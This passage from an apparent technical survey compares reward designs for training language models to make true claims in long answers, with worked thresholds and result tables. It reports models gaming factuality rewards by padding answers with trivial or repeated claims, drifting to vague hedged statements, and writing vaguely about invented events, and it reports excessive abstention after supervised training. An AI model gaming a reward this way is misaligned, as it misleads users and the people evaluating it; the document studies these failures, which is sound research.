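|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained the model to pad its answers, so their results show that the metric is easy to exploit, but not that ordinary training would exploit it. Other experiments suggest that ordinary training can do so. Piché and colleagues found that their trained models gave less detailed answers, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that another reward for long answers rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

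In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) saw a similar drift when they trained a model to describe another model's activations, the numbers the second model computes internally as it reads a text. Penalising false claims throughout training made them less common, but the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the description named Berkeley and Loyola without the penalty, but mentioned only a "likely university setting" with it.

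Bazzani and Mossing then trained a model for 500 steps without the penalty and 50 more with it. Their grading instructions for the last 50 steps gave vague truths almost no credit. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and a language model's rating of their vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The short duration and the grading instructions could each have limited this rise, so the result does not show that withholding credit for vague truths would be enough to limit vagueness in a longer run.

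### Weighting claims by how specific they are

An obvious repair is to give more informative claims a greater weight w. If the weight multiplies both the gain and the loss, a claim adds

w · (p − λ(1 − p)).

Multiplying a claim's gain and loss by the same weight leaves the threshold at t, as with a single answer, so weighting never changes whether a claim is worth making on its own. It does affect which version of a claim to choose when there is room for only one, and it reduces the gain from trivial claims.

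Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much a claim narrows down the possibilities. Their formula is

information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28. "X is a person" is true of everyone, so its value is 0.

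Goren and colleagues use this measure to evaluate edited answers, but it could also serve as the weight w. Suppose the model gives "born in England" a 0.9 chance of being true. At λ = 1, that claim adds 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 to the expected utility, and "born in London" adds more if its probability is above about 0.79. Without weights, "born in London" could never add more than "born in England". But weighting does not always favour the more exact claim. For the botanist's birth at λ = 1, the year 1874 would add more than the decade only if its weight were more than nine times as large. At λ = 4, no weight would be enough, because the year's probability of 0.55 is below the threshold.

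The score that Huang and colleagues use reduces only the gain for vaguer claims. A true claim earns 1 if it is exact and 0.6 if it is vaguer, while a false claim loses 1 either way. The vaguer claim now has a stricter threshold, because its expected score, 0.6p − (1 − p), is positive only when p, its probability of being true, is above 0.625. The botanist's decade of birth has a 0.95 chance of being right, so including it adds 0.52 on average. The exact year is the better choice if its probability of being right is above 0.76.

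If the same reward of 0.6 applied at λ = 4, the exact year would need a probability above 0.87, because a fixed bonus for precision matters less relative to the risk of an error as the penalty grows. The reward is also 0.6 however vague the replacement is. "Born in the nineteenth century" would earn as much as "born in the 1870s", so the model would still gain by choosing the vaguer, safer claim.

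Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones improves finished answers. On LongFact, Huang and colleagues used this method to raise the score from 0.902 with deletion alone to 0.913. Most of the improvement over the original drafts came from removing doubtful claims, and the rest depends on their choice to score a vague but true claim at 0.6.

Goren and colleagues had five models list increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim and kept the most specific version whose confidence exceeded a chosen threshold. They then measured the error rate at different amounts of retained information. Compared with deleting the doubtful claims, this method reduced the area under the resulting curve by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Both methods edit a draft after the model has written it, so these results don't show how a model trained on a weighted utility would behave.

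### Weighting claims by how important they are

A very specific claim can still be of little use. If the botanist had a dog with a unique name, that name would narrow 12.4 million people down to one and get the highest possible information value of 1. Her nationality would get a much lower value, though most readers would rather know it.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much the most important claim affects existing metrics. They had a language model answer each of 6,733 questions with a paragraph, then made a second version of each paragraph in which the key fact was false. In a paragraph about Geronimo's tribe, for example, they changed "Apache" to "Sioux". For questions with a single answer, the false key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they counted only the claims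 a language model labelled vital, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

The unweighted utility has the same weakness. Changing a true claim to a false one lowers the score by 1 + λ points, whether the claim answers the question or gives a minor date. At λ = 4, a paragraph with 20 true background claims and a wrong answer still scores 16. With a weight of 10 on the answer, the same paragraph would score −20.

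Omissions are harder to detect than false claims. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact instead of falsifying it, FActScore and accuracy on the vital claims barely changed. An omission does lower the utility, because the answer loses the points that the missing claim would have earned. But unless claims are weighted by importance, the model can recover those points by adding any other true claim.

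The labels helped much less for biographies. On open-ended prompts, which include biographies, a false key fact lowered FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8% and accuracy on vital claims from 82.7% to 75.4%. The language model had labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one error still had little effect. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace or their achievements. They leave open where the weights should come from, and suggest that this may depend on the topic and on what users want.

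*MAD-Fact* (2025) collects answers to the same question from several other models and treats a claim as more important the more of those answers mention it. The metric in *Beyond Precision* (2026) checks whether an answer covers the relevant facts, and gives core biographical details more weight than peripheral ones.

Weighting facts by how many models mention them can conflict with weighting them by specificity. A fact that every model mentions gets a high weight in *MAD-Fact*, but it is likely to be well known, so it may be too unsurprising to get much weight in CORE. Multiplying the two weights would favour facts that are both specific and widely mentioned, and would give little credit for a rare fact even if the user needed it.

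In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use such weights in training. The model splits its own answer into claims, checks them against reference documents and rates from 1 to 5 how informative each one is for the question. The reward for a true claim and the penalty for a false one both grow with this rating, so the weighting alone does not change the threshold.

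But Wen and colleagues add a second reward for informative sentences, to discourage refusals and very short answers. It depends on the ratings and not on whether the claims are true, which lowers the threshold. If including a claim brings a bonus b whether or not it is true, the condition for including it becomes

p > (λ − b/w)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a bonus equal to a fifth of the claim's weight would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The bonus grows with the logarithm of a sentence's total informativeness, so each further claim in the same sentence adds less to it.

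On biographies, this training reduced the average number of incorrect claims from 12.5 to 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, while correct claims fell only from 17.6 to 17.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, incorrect claims fell from 23.1 to 15.5 and correct ones from 20.9 to 17.5. The unweighted utility at λ = 1, calculated from these averages, rises from 5.1 to 6.3 for Llama and from −2.2 to 2.0 for Qwen. These figures compare the original models with models trained using the full method, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

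## How do other rewards for long answers select claims?

Under the additive utility, a claim belongs in an answer if its probability p of being true exceeds the threshold t, whatever else the answer contains. Most other rewards for long answers score the response as a whole, so the value of a claim depends on the other claims in it. We can compare these rewards by asking when adding a claim raises the expected score.

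Other rewards can be tested on the six claims about the botanist, which have probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The additive utility keeps the first four at λ = 1 and the first two at λ = 4.

### A fixed cost for each claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the reward most similar to the additive utility. Each claim adds z − ε to the reward, where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed penalty. A claim that is true with probability p adds p − ε on average, so including it raises the expected reward when p > ε. This is the additive utility with t = ε, on the scale that He and colleagues consider for single answers.

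Liu and Wang tried values of ε from 0 to 1 and found the best trade-off between accuracy and recall at ε = 0.6, which corresponds to λ = 1.5. At that value, the model should keep the first three claims about the botanist, and including the claim that she taught in Edinburgh does not change the expected reward.

An answer gets −1 if it is malformed, or if automated checks find it irrelevant, unverifiable or inconsistent with the model's reasoning. An answer with three true claims and seven false ones scores −3, so a model would score higher by breaking the format than by giving that answer. The model also outputs a confidence for each claim, and a filter removes claims below 0.8 before the model writes the final text. A claim with a probability of 0.7 therefore earns points in training but is left out of the final text. If the stated confidence is accurate, the final biography contains only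 the botanist's profession and nationality, as at λ = 4.

Liu and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small openly available model, in several stages. The model first learned to list claims with confidence values. It then learned better confidence values from DPO pairs that contained the same claims with different confidence. After that, reinforcement learning applied the claim reward, using 4,000 prompts. Liu and Wang kept the stages apart because a single reward for truth and calibration made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence values above 0.9. The table shows the share of claims that were true after each of the last three stages.

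| Stage completed | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and relevance | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Claim reward | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The claim reward added only 0.4 to 1.9 points, while the confidence training before it added 4.4 to 15.5. Better confidence estimates help the filter remove false claims, which probably explains much of the larger gain.

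### Precision with a moving threshold

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, start from average accuracy, which they call precision. If F of an answer's T claims are supported, the answer scores F/(T + 1). Adding a claim with probability p changes the expected score to (F + p)/(T + 2), where F now stands for the expected number of supported claims. This is an improvement when (F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), which simplifies to

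p > F/(T + 1).

The threshold for adding a claim is therefore the answer's current score. An empty answer scores 0, so including the botanist's profession raises the score to 0.49. Adding her nationality raises it to 0.627, and adding her specialism in mosses raises it to 0.658. The Edinburgh claim, at 0.60, is now below the threshold and would lower the score to 0.646, so the best biography has three claims.

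The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also rewards longer answers. Without it, the reward would be average accuracy, which favours answers with a single claim.

The threshold for adding a claim depends on the claims already in the answer, so the reward is strict on familiar subjects and lenient on obscure ones. If a model has already made 20 claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, the threshold is 0.905, and adding a claim with a 0.9 chance lowers the score. But if everything it could say about someone has a 0.3 chance of being true, each additional guess raises the score. Under the additive utility, each of those guesses would lower the score at any λ above 0.43. An answer with no claims gets the lowest score of any well-formed answer, so this reward gives the model no reason to abstain.

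The full reward has two more terms:

F/(T + 1) + α · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's).

The logarithm pays for detail. For a given F, it lowers the threshold to

[F/(T + 1)] / [1 + α(T + 2) · log((F + 2)/(F + 1))].

For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.72 at α = 0.01 and to 0.65 at α = 0.1. In the botanist's biography, α = 0.1 lowers the threshold just enough to include the claim about Edinburgh, but α = 0.01 does not.

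The judge's preference matters more than its small weight suggests. If a claim raises the chance of winning the comparison by Δ, the threshold falls by μ(T + 2)Δ. In the 40-claim answer with μ = 0.1, each percentage point of Δ lowers the threshold by 0.042. If a claim makes the answer less likely to win, the threshold rises.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 3,000 synthetic prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They measured precision with VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims and searches the web for support. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

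| α | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Their main model uses μ = 0.1 and no logarithm. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and its answers contain 23% more supported claims. DPO reaches almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate is only 37.8%.

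Raising α from 0 to 0.1, with μ fixed at 0.1, added about 21 claims per answer. Of these, 71% were supported, close to the 73% for the model trained without the logarithm. In theory, the logarithm should let in more doubtful claims, but the model seems to have found easier claims to make instead of taking more risks. The falling win rate suggests that many of the added claims were of little use. The additive utility doesn't measure usefulness either, and for every λ from 1 to 20 it ranks the model with the lowest win rate first.

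Liu and Wang report much higher accuracy for their fixed-cost pipeline than for this main model, with 90.2% against 79.4% on LongFact. But they copied the lower figure from the earlier paper, whose evaluation gives the original Llama model 60.0% on LongFact, while theirs gives it 74.5%. From these baselines, smoothed precision gained 19.4 points and the fixed-cost pipeline gained 15.7. On biographies, the gains were 21.2 and 20.2 points respectively, so the figures do not show that either reward is better.

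### A reward for faultless answers only

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). A language model compares the whole response with retrieved web pages. The response gets 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Adding a claim can never raise this reward, and an answer with no claims always gets 1. If errors are independent and the checker catches all of them, the botanist's biography has an expected reward of 0.98 with one claim, 0.88 with two, 0.66 with three and 0.03 with all six.

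How much a guess lowers the expected reward depends on how good the rest of the answer is. A claim with a 0.5 chance of being true lowers the expected reward by 0.33 when it follows the first three claims, but by only 0.016 when it follows all six. A false claim doesn't lower the reward if the retrieved pages don't contradict it.

What keeps the answers from shrinking is mainly the KL term, which holds the model near its starting point. With a reward r(y) and a KL weight β, the ideal trained model gives each response y a probability proportional to

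π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model π₀. Training therefore doesn't favour a short faultless answer over a long faultless one, but it makes long answers rarer because fewer of them are faultless.

Suppose the starting model gives all six claims about the botanist 90% of the time, gives only the first two 9% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. If training removes every faulty response and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the shares become about 24% for all six claims, 67% for the first two and 8% for abstaining. Abstaining gets the highest expected reward but remains uncommon because the starting model rarely did it.

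Real training only approximates this ideal. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied β, they found that the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers at 0.001 but not at 0.003. Both values are so small that the formula would eliminate practically all faulty answers, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. They nevertheless used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, one of their two main models, and 0.003 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. As a second safeguard, they stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark.

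The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's average share of false claims on biographies and WildHallucinations, another long-answer benchmark, from 61.9% to 37.5%, which the paper reports as a 39.3% relative reduction. The share was 53.4% with DPO and 40.6% with reinforcement learning that used VeriScore precision as the reward. For Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR lowered the share from 66.2% to 37.7%.

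The average number of claims in the 8B model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the net reduction was in false claims. At λ = 1, the additive utility calculated from these averages rises from −12.4 to 3.6.

Binary RAR also lowered scores less on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests. The score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with binary RAR and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to binary RAR's lack of partial credit, which leaves less to gain from superficial changes in style. But the loss with VeriScore is more than twice the 10% limit, so the two training runs may not have used the same stopping rule.

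For a short question, Binary RAR gives 1 for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The formula for three-way rewards then gives t = 1, so answering is never better than abstaining, and again only the starting model's existing tendency to answer keeps it answering. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test. The percentages of right answers were calculated from the reported error rates and conditional accuracy.

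| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

The abstract gives the reductions in wrong answers as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points; the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The model lost one right answer for about every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and one for about every five on GPQA. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not removed its ability to give the answers it withheld.

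The trained model is still far from a threshold of 1. Only 40% of its attempted PopQA answers are right, and at λ = 1 it would score below 0. The KL term and early stopping therefore did much to determine how cautious the model became, and neither lets the designer choose a threshold in advance.

### Credit for covering a list of facts

None of these rewards specifies which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, prepare a checklist of facts for each question. They sample eight answers from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones, about ten or eleven per question. The checklist therefore contains only facts the model could already state.

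Their reward, KLCF, is a weighted sum of three main parts:

- recall, the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly;
- checklist precision, the share of the attempted checklist facts that the answer gets right;
- truthfulness, the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in the answer.

The best weights in their tests were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting and penalise excessive length.

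A claim outside the checklist affects only truthfulness, so it raises the main reward when its score is above the answer's current average. Claims on the checklist also earn recall. Suppose an answer has n claims, all on a checklist of N facts, and their average probability is m. If the truthfulness score of each claim equals its probability, one more checklist claim is worth including when

p > 3m / (3 + (n + 1)/N).

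Suppose the checklist contains the six facts about the botanist. After the answer gives her profession, the threshold is 0.88, so the best answer also includes her nationality. The threshold then falls to 0.81, which excludes her specialism in mosses. If her nationality were not on the checklist, it would need a score above 0.98, and the best biography would omit it. As with smoothed precision, an answer with no claims gets 0 for all three parts, so even a poor guess scores higher than abstaining.

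Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 13,000 questions. The table shows how the weights affected FActScore and results on LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers about Wikipedia topics. Recall on LongWiki is measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
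| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

Rewarding only average truthfulness favours answers with a few safe claims, and recall fell by almost half. When the checklist was the only reward, claims outside it went unchecked and precision fell slightly. Reinforcement learning with FActScore as the reward reached a FActScore of 54.8% but lowered LongWiki recall to 0.532.

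Much of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning to answer questions at all. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the ordinary post-trained version, already had a FActScore of 61.1%. Applying KLCF to that version raised the score to 65.0%, a much smaller gain. Recall on LongFact, which measures coverage, rose far more, from 0.412 to 0.686.

### Comparing the rewards on one scale

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward with their own method. They scored answers by F1, which combines precision with recall against a target of K supported claims. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, and S is at most K, then

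F1 = 2S/(K + T).

Adding a claim raises F1 when p > S/(K + T), which is half the current F1. If an answer's F1 is 0.7, adding any claim with more than a 0.35 chance of being true therefore raises it. The next table applies each rule to the botanist's biography and to six claims about an obscure person that each have a 0.3 chance of being true. It leaves out the KL term and the other additions, and sets both N and K to 6.

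| Reward or metric | Threshold for one more claim | Claims kept: botanist | Claims kept: obscure person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed cost, ε = 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Smoothed precision | F/(T + 1) | 3 | 6 |
| Binary RAR | none is low enough | 0 | 0 |
| KLCF | 3m/(3 + (n + 1)/N) | 2 | 6 |
| F1 | half the current F1 | 5 | 6 |

Luo and colleagues use no reward of this kind. They split the model's reasoning into steps and label a step reliable if the share of its claims with supporting evidence reaches a chosen cut-off. This rule resembles the one for keeping or withholding a whole draft, but it applies to each step. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. For the 4B and 8B Qwen models, a second stage trains the model to match a larger one. The table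 gives average F1, in per cent, on five benchmarks.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Their method did best on every model, even though it shortened the Qwen models' final answers by 56% to 63%. But GPT-5 was also the judge in the evaluation, and this was the only method that trained models on answers GPT-5 had rewritten.

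The two reinforcement learning rewards helped Llama but hardly changed the smaller Qwen models. Luo and colleagues' Binary RAR training run probably changed Qwen3-8B much less than the original run by Chen, Asai and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 39.9% before training and 40.1% after it, whereas the averages from the original run imply a rise from about 35% to 51% with K = 20, for example. F1's low threshold probably doesn't explain the small change. Although it penalises a model for withholding claims that are more likely false than true, the biographies in the original run kept nearly all their correct claims and lost most of the false ones.

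## How can a model be trained when nobody tells it what is true?

Penalising false claims requires some way of telling which claims are false. A program can check quiz answers against an answer key, but a biography has no key, and checking one by hand is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per model-written biography, and annotating 505 of them cost about $2,000. Checking by hand would take far longer and cost far more for reinforcement learning, which can use tens of thousands of responses.

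The model's own answers can also be used to judge its claims, which is less expensive. If a model answers the same question many times, it tends to repeat the facts it has learned well and vary its guesses. Agreement between its answers, known as self-consistency, can therefore be used to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

### Measuring agreement

Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split passages into claims and turn each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B, a small openly available model, then answered each question 20 times. The claim's truth score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Tian and colleagues averaged these scores over each passage, paired higher-scoring passages with lower-scoring ones, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

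They also built pairs by checking the claims against Wikipedia and kept the rest of the training the same. The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per response, which show how much worse the model does when training relies on agreement instead of an outside source.

| Model and task | Before | Wikipedia verdicts | Agreement verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
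| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

On biographies, training with agreement as the signal removed about as many false claims as training with Wikipedia as the reference, but it also removed some true ones. It helped less on medical questions, where Llama 1 made slightly more false claims than before the training.

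One weakness of this truth score is that it depends only on the model's answers to the question, not on what the claim says. Suppose a passage calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist, and the model answers "cello" all 20 times. The most common answer has a share of 1, so the false claim gets a perfect score.

### The ReSearch procedure

Piché and colleagues compare each claim directly with the model's other drafts. Their procedure, ReSearch, also ranks drafts by the additive utility instead of average accuracy. For each prompt, it works as follows:

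1. The model writes 16 drafts of up to four sentences each.
2. The model splits the drafts into claims, and names the subject in each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. For each claim, the model reads a random selection of sentences from the drafts and gives a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to be true. It does this for several selections, and the average is the claim's estimated probability p.
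4. Claims with p above the target accuracy t go into a new prompt, which tells the model to include these facts but not to limit itself to them. The model writes another 16 drafts from this prompt, and the cycle repeats until it has written 48.
5. The program adds a fixed sentence of abstention, with a utility of 0.
6. The program gives each draft an expected utility, the sum of p − λ(1 − p) over its claims, and ranks all the responses.

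The prompt in the third step calls the sentences "sources", although the model wrote them all. The names of people and events come from Wikipedia, but the training uses none of its text.

Piché and colleagues show two drafts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The first credited him with the Harvard Mark I computer, which was Howard Aiken's project, and also mentioned his 1945 essay "As We May Think". This draft had an expected utility of 4.73. The model then wrote a second draft from a list of likely claims, such as that Bush was American and that he was an engineer. The second draft omitted both the false claim about the computer and the true detail about the essay, but its expected utility was higher, at 9.48.

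### Learning from the ranked drafts

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the top-ranked response. If no draft has an expected utility above 0, that response is the abstention. DPO uses four pairs, matching each of the two best responses with each of the two worst. Neither method trains on an abstention that ranks in the middle.

The third method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), uses every response and the size of its utility. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to training language models on human preferences. For each of k responses to a prompt, RLOO calculates

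A = R − (average reward of the other k − 1 responses),

where R is the response's own reward. Training makes the response more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, and the size of the change grows with A. Suppose a prompt has three drafts and an abstention:

| Response | Utility | Average of the other three | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful draft | 6 | −0.67 | 6.67 |
| Mediocre draft | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
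| Abstention | 0 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| Draft full of errors | −4 | 2.67 | −6.67 |

The abstention becomes less probable because the drafts average more than 0. If the drafts had scored 1, −3 and −7 instead, A would be 3 for the abstention and 4.33 for the best draft, so both would become more probable. RLOO can therefore teach a model to abstain on obscure subjects and answer questions about familiar ones without labels marking which subjects are obscure.

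The average is a baseline that reduces random variation in the updates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the update unbiased, meaning it points, on average, towards a higher expected reward. GRPO, a closely related algorithm that many later papers use, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

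Ahmadian and colleagues' formula assumes that the current model wrote all the responses and that they all answer the same prompt. Piché and colleagues collected their responses in advance, and the later drafts came from prompts that already listed likely facts. Their version of RLOO is therefore not strictly guaranteed to give an unbiased update.

### Results with Llama 2 and Mistral

Piché and colleagues trained two 7B models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral, to write biographies and summaries of historical events. Each task had 7,000 training subjects and 800 test subjects, many of them very obscure. They set the target accuracy to 0.5, so λ was 1 and the utility was the number of true claims minus the number of false ones. In the tests, Llama 2 70B judged the claims against the subject's Wikipedia page. The models had never trained on this judge's verdicts, so they could not have learned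 its particular weaknesses.

The table shows the results for Llama 2. "Cautious prompt" means the untrained model with an instruction not to answer if it doesn't know the subject. Claims are averaged over all prompts, including those the model declined to answer.

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Claims | Abstention | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 0.45 | 13.5 | 1% | −1.14 |
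| | Cautious prompt | 0.48 | 11.9 | 11% | −0.34 |
| | Supervised | 0.90 | 3.9 | 73% | 3.12 |
| | DPO | 0.86 | 6.1 | 52% | 4.65 |
| | RLOO | 0.91 | 7.3 | 50% | 6.24 |
| History | Original | 0.36 | 14.5 | 0% | −4.02 |
| | Cautious prompt | 0.39 | 13.6 | 4% | −2.86 |
| | Supervised | 0.61 | 5.6 | 59% | 1.42 |
| | DPO | 0.62 | 13.6 | 16% | 3.46 |
| | RLOO | 0.61 | 8.8 | 35% | 2.08 |

RLOO almost halved the number of claims in the biographies because the trained model declined half the prompts. When it did answer, it made about 15 claims, compared with 14 before training. The numbers of true and false claims can be calculated from the utility at λ = 1 and the total number of claims. Even counting the prompts it declined, the RLOO model made slightly more true claims per prompt than the original model, averaging 6.8 compared with 6.2. False claims fell from 7.3 per prompt to 0.6.

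Mistral became more cautious and lost some true claims:

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Claims | Abstention | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 0.31 | 13.3 | 1% | −5.13 |
| | Supervised | 0.85 | 2.0 | 82% | 1.47 |
| | DPO | 0.83 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.02 |
| | RLOO | 0.84 | 3.3 | 71% | 2.52 |
| History | Original | 0.30 | 13.2 | 0% | −5.23 |
| | Supervised | 0.68 | 3.7 | 69% | 1.36 |
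| | DPO | 0.66 | 5.0 | 53% | 1.70 |
| | RLOO | 0.67 | 4.2 | 56% | 1.55 |

With RLOO, Mistral's true claims per biography prompt fell from 4.1 to 2.9, while its false ones fell from 9.2 to 0.4.

For both models, RLOO had the highest utility of the three methods on biographies, and DPO had the highest on history. Supervised fine-tuning came last in all four comparisons because it made the models abstain too often. On biographies, it made Llama 2 abstain 73% of the time, although the search it was trained to imitate abstained only 57% of the time. This may be because the abstention is always the same sentence, which is much easier to learn than a different biography for every person.

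A score that ignores abstentions hides this excess. On the original FActScore benchmark, the supervised Llama 2 scored 93.0 and the DPO version 87.6, even though the supervised version had the lower utility on both of Piché and colleagues' own tasks. Two earlier methods for reducing false claims in Llama 2 had scored 36.8 and 46.7, but these scores also don't reflect how often each model answered.

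Piché and colleagues compared ReSearch with a simpler search that wrote 48 drafts in one round and ranked them by average accuracy. If the best draft's expected accuracy was below 50%, the simpler search ranked abstaining above it. Training Llama 2 with RLOO on the simpler search's data gave the same accuracy on biographies as ReSearch, 0.91, but the model declined 85% of prompts and its utility was only 1.50. ReSearch changes both the search and the ranking, and each change helped when tested separately. Extra rounds raised the score more than extra drafts in a single round, and they used fewer tokens because the program could reuse its estimates for repeated claims.

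Training a small model sometimes worked better than prompting a large one. With the cautious prompt, Llama 2 70B had a utility of 2.44 on biographies and −1.23 on history, below all three trained 7B versions. But Mixtral 8x7B, a larger relative of Mistral, reached 2.86 on biographies with the same prompt, slightly above the best trained Mistral. Mixtral almost never declined to answer and made far more claims.

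### Less detail, and invented events

The counts of true claims make the trained models look more informative than they are. The original Llama 2 wrote that the country singer Vince Gill was born in Oklahoma in 1957, and it gave exact numbers of awards. The RLOO version mentioned "numerous awards and accolades" and praised his soulful voice and versatile guitar playing, then repeated both claims later in the same biography. Repeated claims earn points again unless the program removes them.

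The trained models generally gave less specific answers than the original models, as rated by Llama 2 70B. The answers chosen by the search were already less specific, because vaguer claims agree with more of the other drafts. For most combinations of model and task, DPO and RLOO reduced detail further than supervised fine-tuning did. Piché and colleagues say this is because supervised fine-tuning only imitates the search, while DPO and RLOO also optimise the utility.

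They then tested the models on 30 subjects per task that GPT-4 had invented. A model should always decline to answer about these, and most of the trained models did so at high rates, although their training data contained no invented subjects. The exceptions were the DPO and RLOO versions of Llama 2, which seldom declined when the subject was an invented historical event. The supervised version declined for all of these events.

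Piché and colleagues suspect that these versions had over-optimised the utility by learning to write vaguely about events they did not know. From the name of an invented battle, a model can guess that two armies fought and that the outcome mattered. Every draft can include those claims, and the model then rates them as likely because the drafts agree. When given the cautious prompt, the untrained Llama 2 already declined to write about most invented people, but not most invented events. Its developers may have trained it to be careful about people in particular.

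### How wrong verdicts move the threshold

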